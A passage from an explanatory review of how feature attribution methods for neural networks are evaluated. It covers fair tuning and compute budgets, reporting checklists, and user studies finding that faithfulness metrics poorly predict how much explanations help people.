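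### Settings and computing budgets

If a researcher tries five settings of a new method and keeps the best, while rival methods run with default settings, luck alone gives the new method an advantage. When all five settings are equally good and their measured scores are independent and normally distributed, the best score will average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of trials, chooses settings on one set of inputs and reports results on another. Tuning on the metric used for the comparison also favours methods with many settings, because they have more ways to fit the metric's quirks.

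Researchers comparing methods must also decide whether to give each one the same computing time. The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through a network, while LIME and KernelSHAP may need thousands of forward passes. An equal time limit shows what a user with that much computing time would get, but not which formula is better, because a sampling method with too few samples mostly returns noise. Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more computation before reporting that two methods disagree. Reporting quality at several time limits would help with both comparisons.

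Their reporting checklist also covers whether authors keep the signs of the scores and whether they clip, smooth or normalise the map before displaying it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a similar document for each metric, listing its target property, assumptions, validation evidence and relation to other metrics. Readers can see these choices in such records, but a fully documented comparison can still use an invalid metric.

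### What people can do with explanations

Several studies have asked whether explanations with better faithfulness scores help people more. Nguyen and colleagues examined this for image classification in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). They found no relationship between automatic metrics and how well people and the AI performed together, according to a later summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Participants often succeeded despite poor heat maps, probably because they could recognise the images themselves.

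Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. Participants studied explanations alongside a model's outputs, then predicted its output for new images. The usefulness of each attribution method varied widely between scenarios. Faithfulness scores did not clearly predict how much a method helped, and on some datasets the relationship was negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers the same experiments, concludes that current faithfulness metrics predict usefulness poorly.

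These studies compared maps from different methods, which differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness, so a faithful but cluttered map could help people less than a simpler one. A noisy faithfulness score will also correlate weakly with human performance, even if faithfulness itself helps people a great deal.

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on whether a short section of the curve contained an added peak or valley, which random fluctuations made hard to see. The highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that section, depending on the group, and the rest of the highlighting was shifted to one side. It otherwise looked the same in every group. After 20 practice trials with feedback,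 participants made 20 predictions without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The falls from 100% to 70% and from 85% to 70% were statistically significant. Baer and colleagues did not correct for their five planned comparisons, but the significant falls would remain so after a Bonferroni correction. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

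They interpret the small change between 70% and 55% as evidence of a threshold. A simpler reading is that accuracy could not fall much further, since it was already within five points of guessing. The study still shows that large errors in an explanation can harm understanding when people cannot rely on what they already know. It used no real model or attribution method, and every error was a sideways shift, so the percentages do not translate into scores on a deletion test.

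An entirely correct explanation can still fail to help users. Even with perfect highlighting, many participants performed close to chance. The highlighting showed them where to look but not what the AI had detected there, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern.

In response to such results, Dembinsky and colleagues treat faithfulness and usefulness as separate aims that need separate tests. They point out that a person who sees an odd map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong. Usefulness also depends on the task and the reader. A map that outlines a bird can help someone name the bird, even if the network relied on the branch under it.
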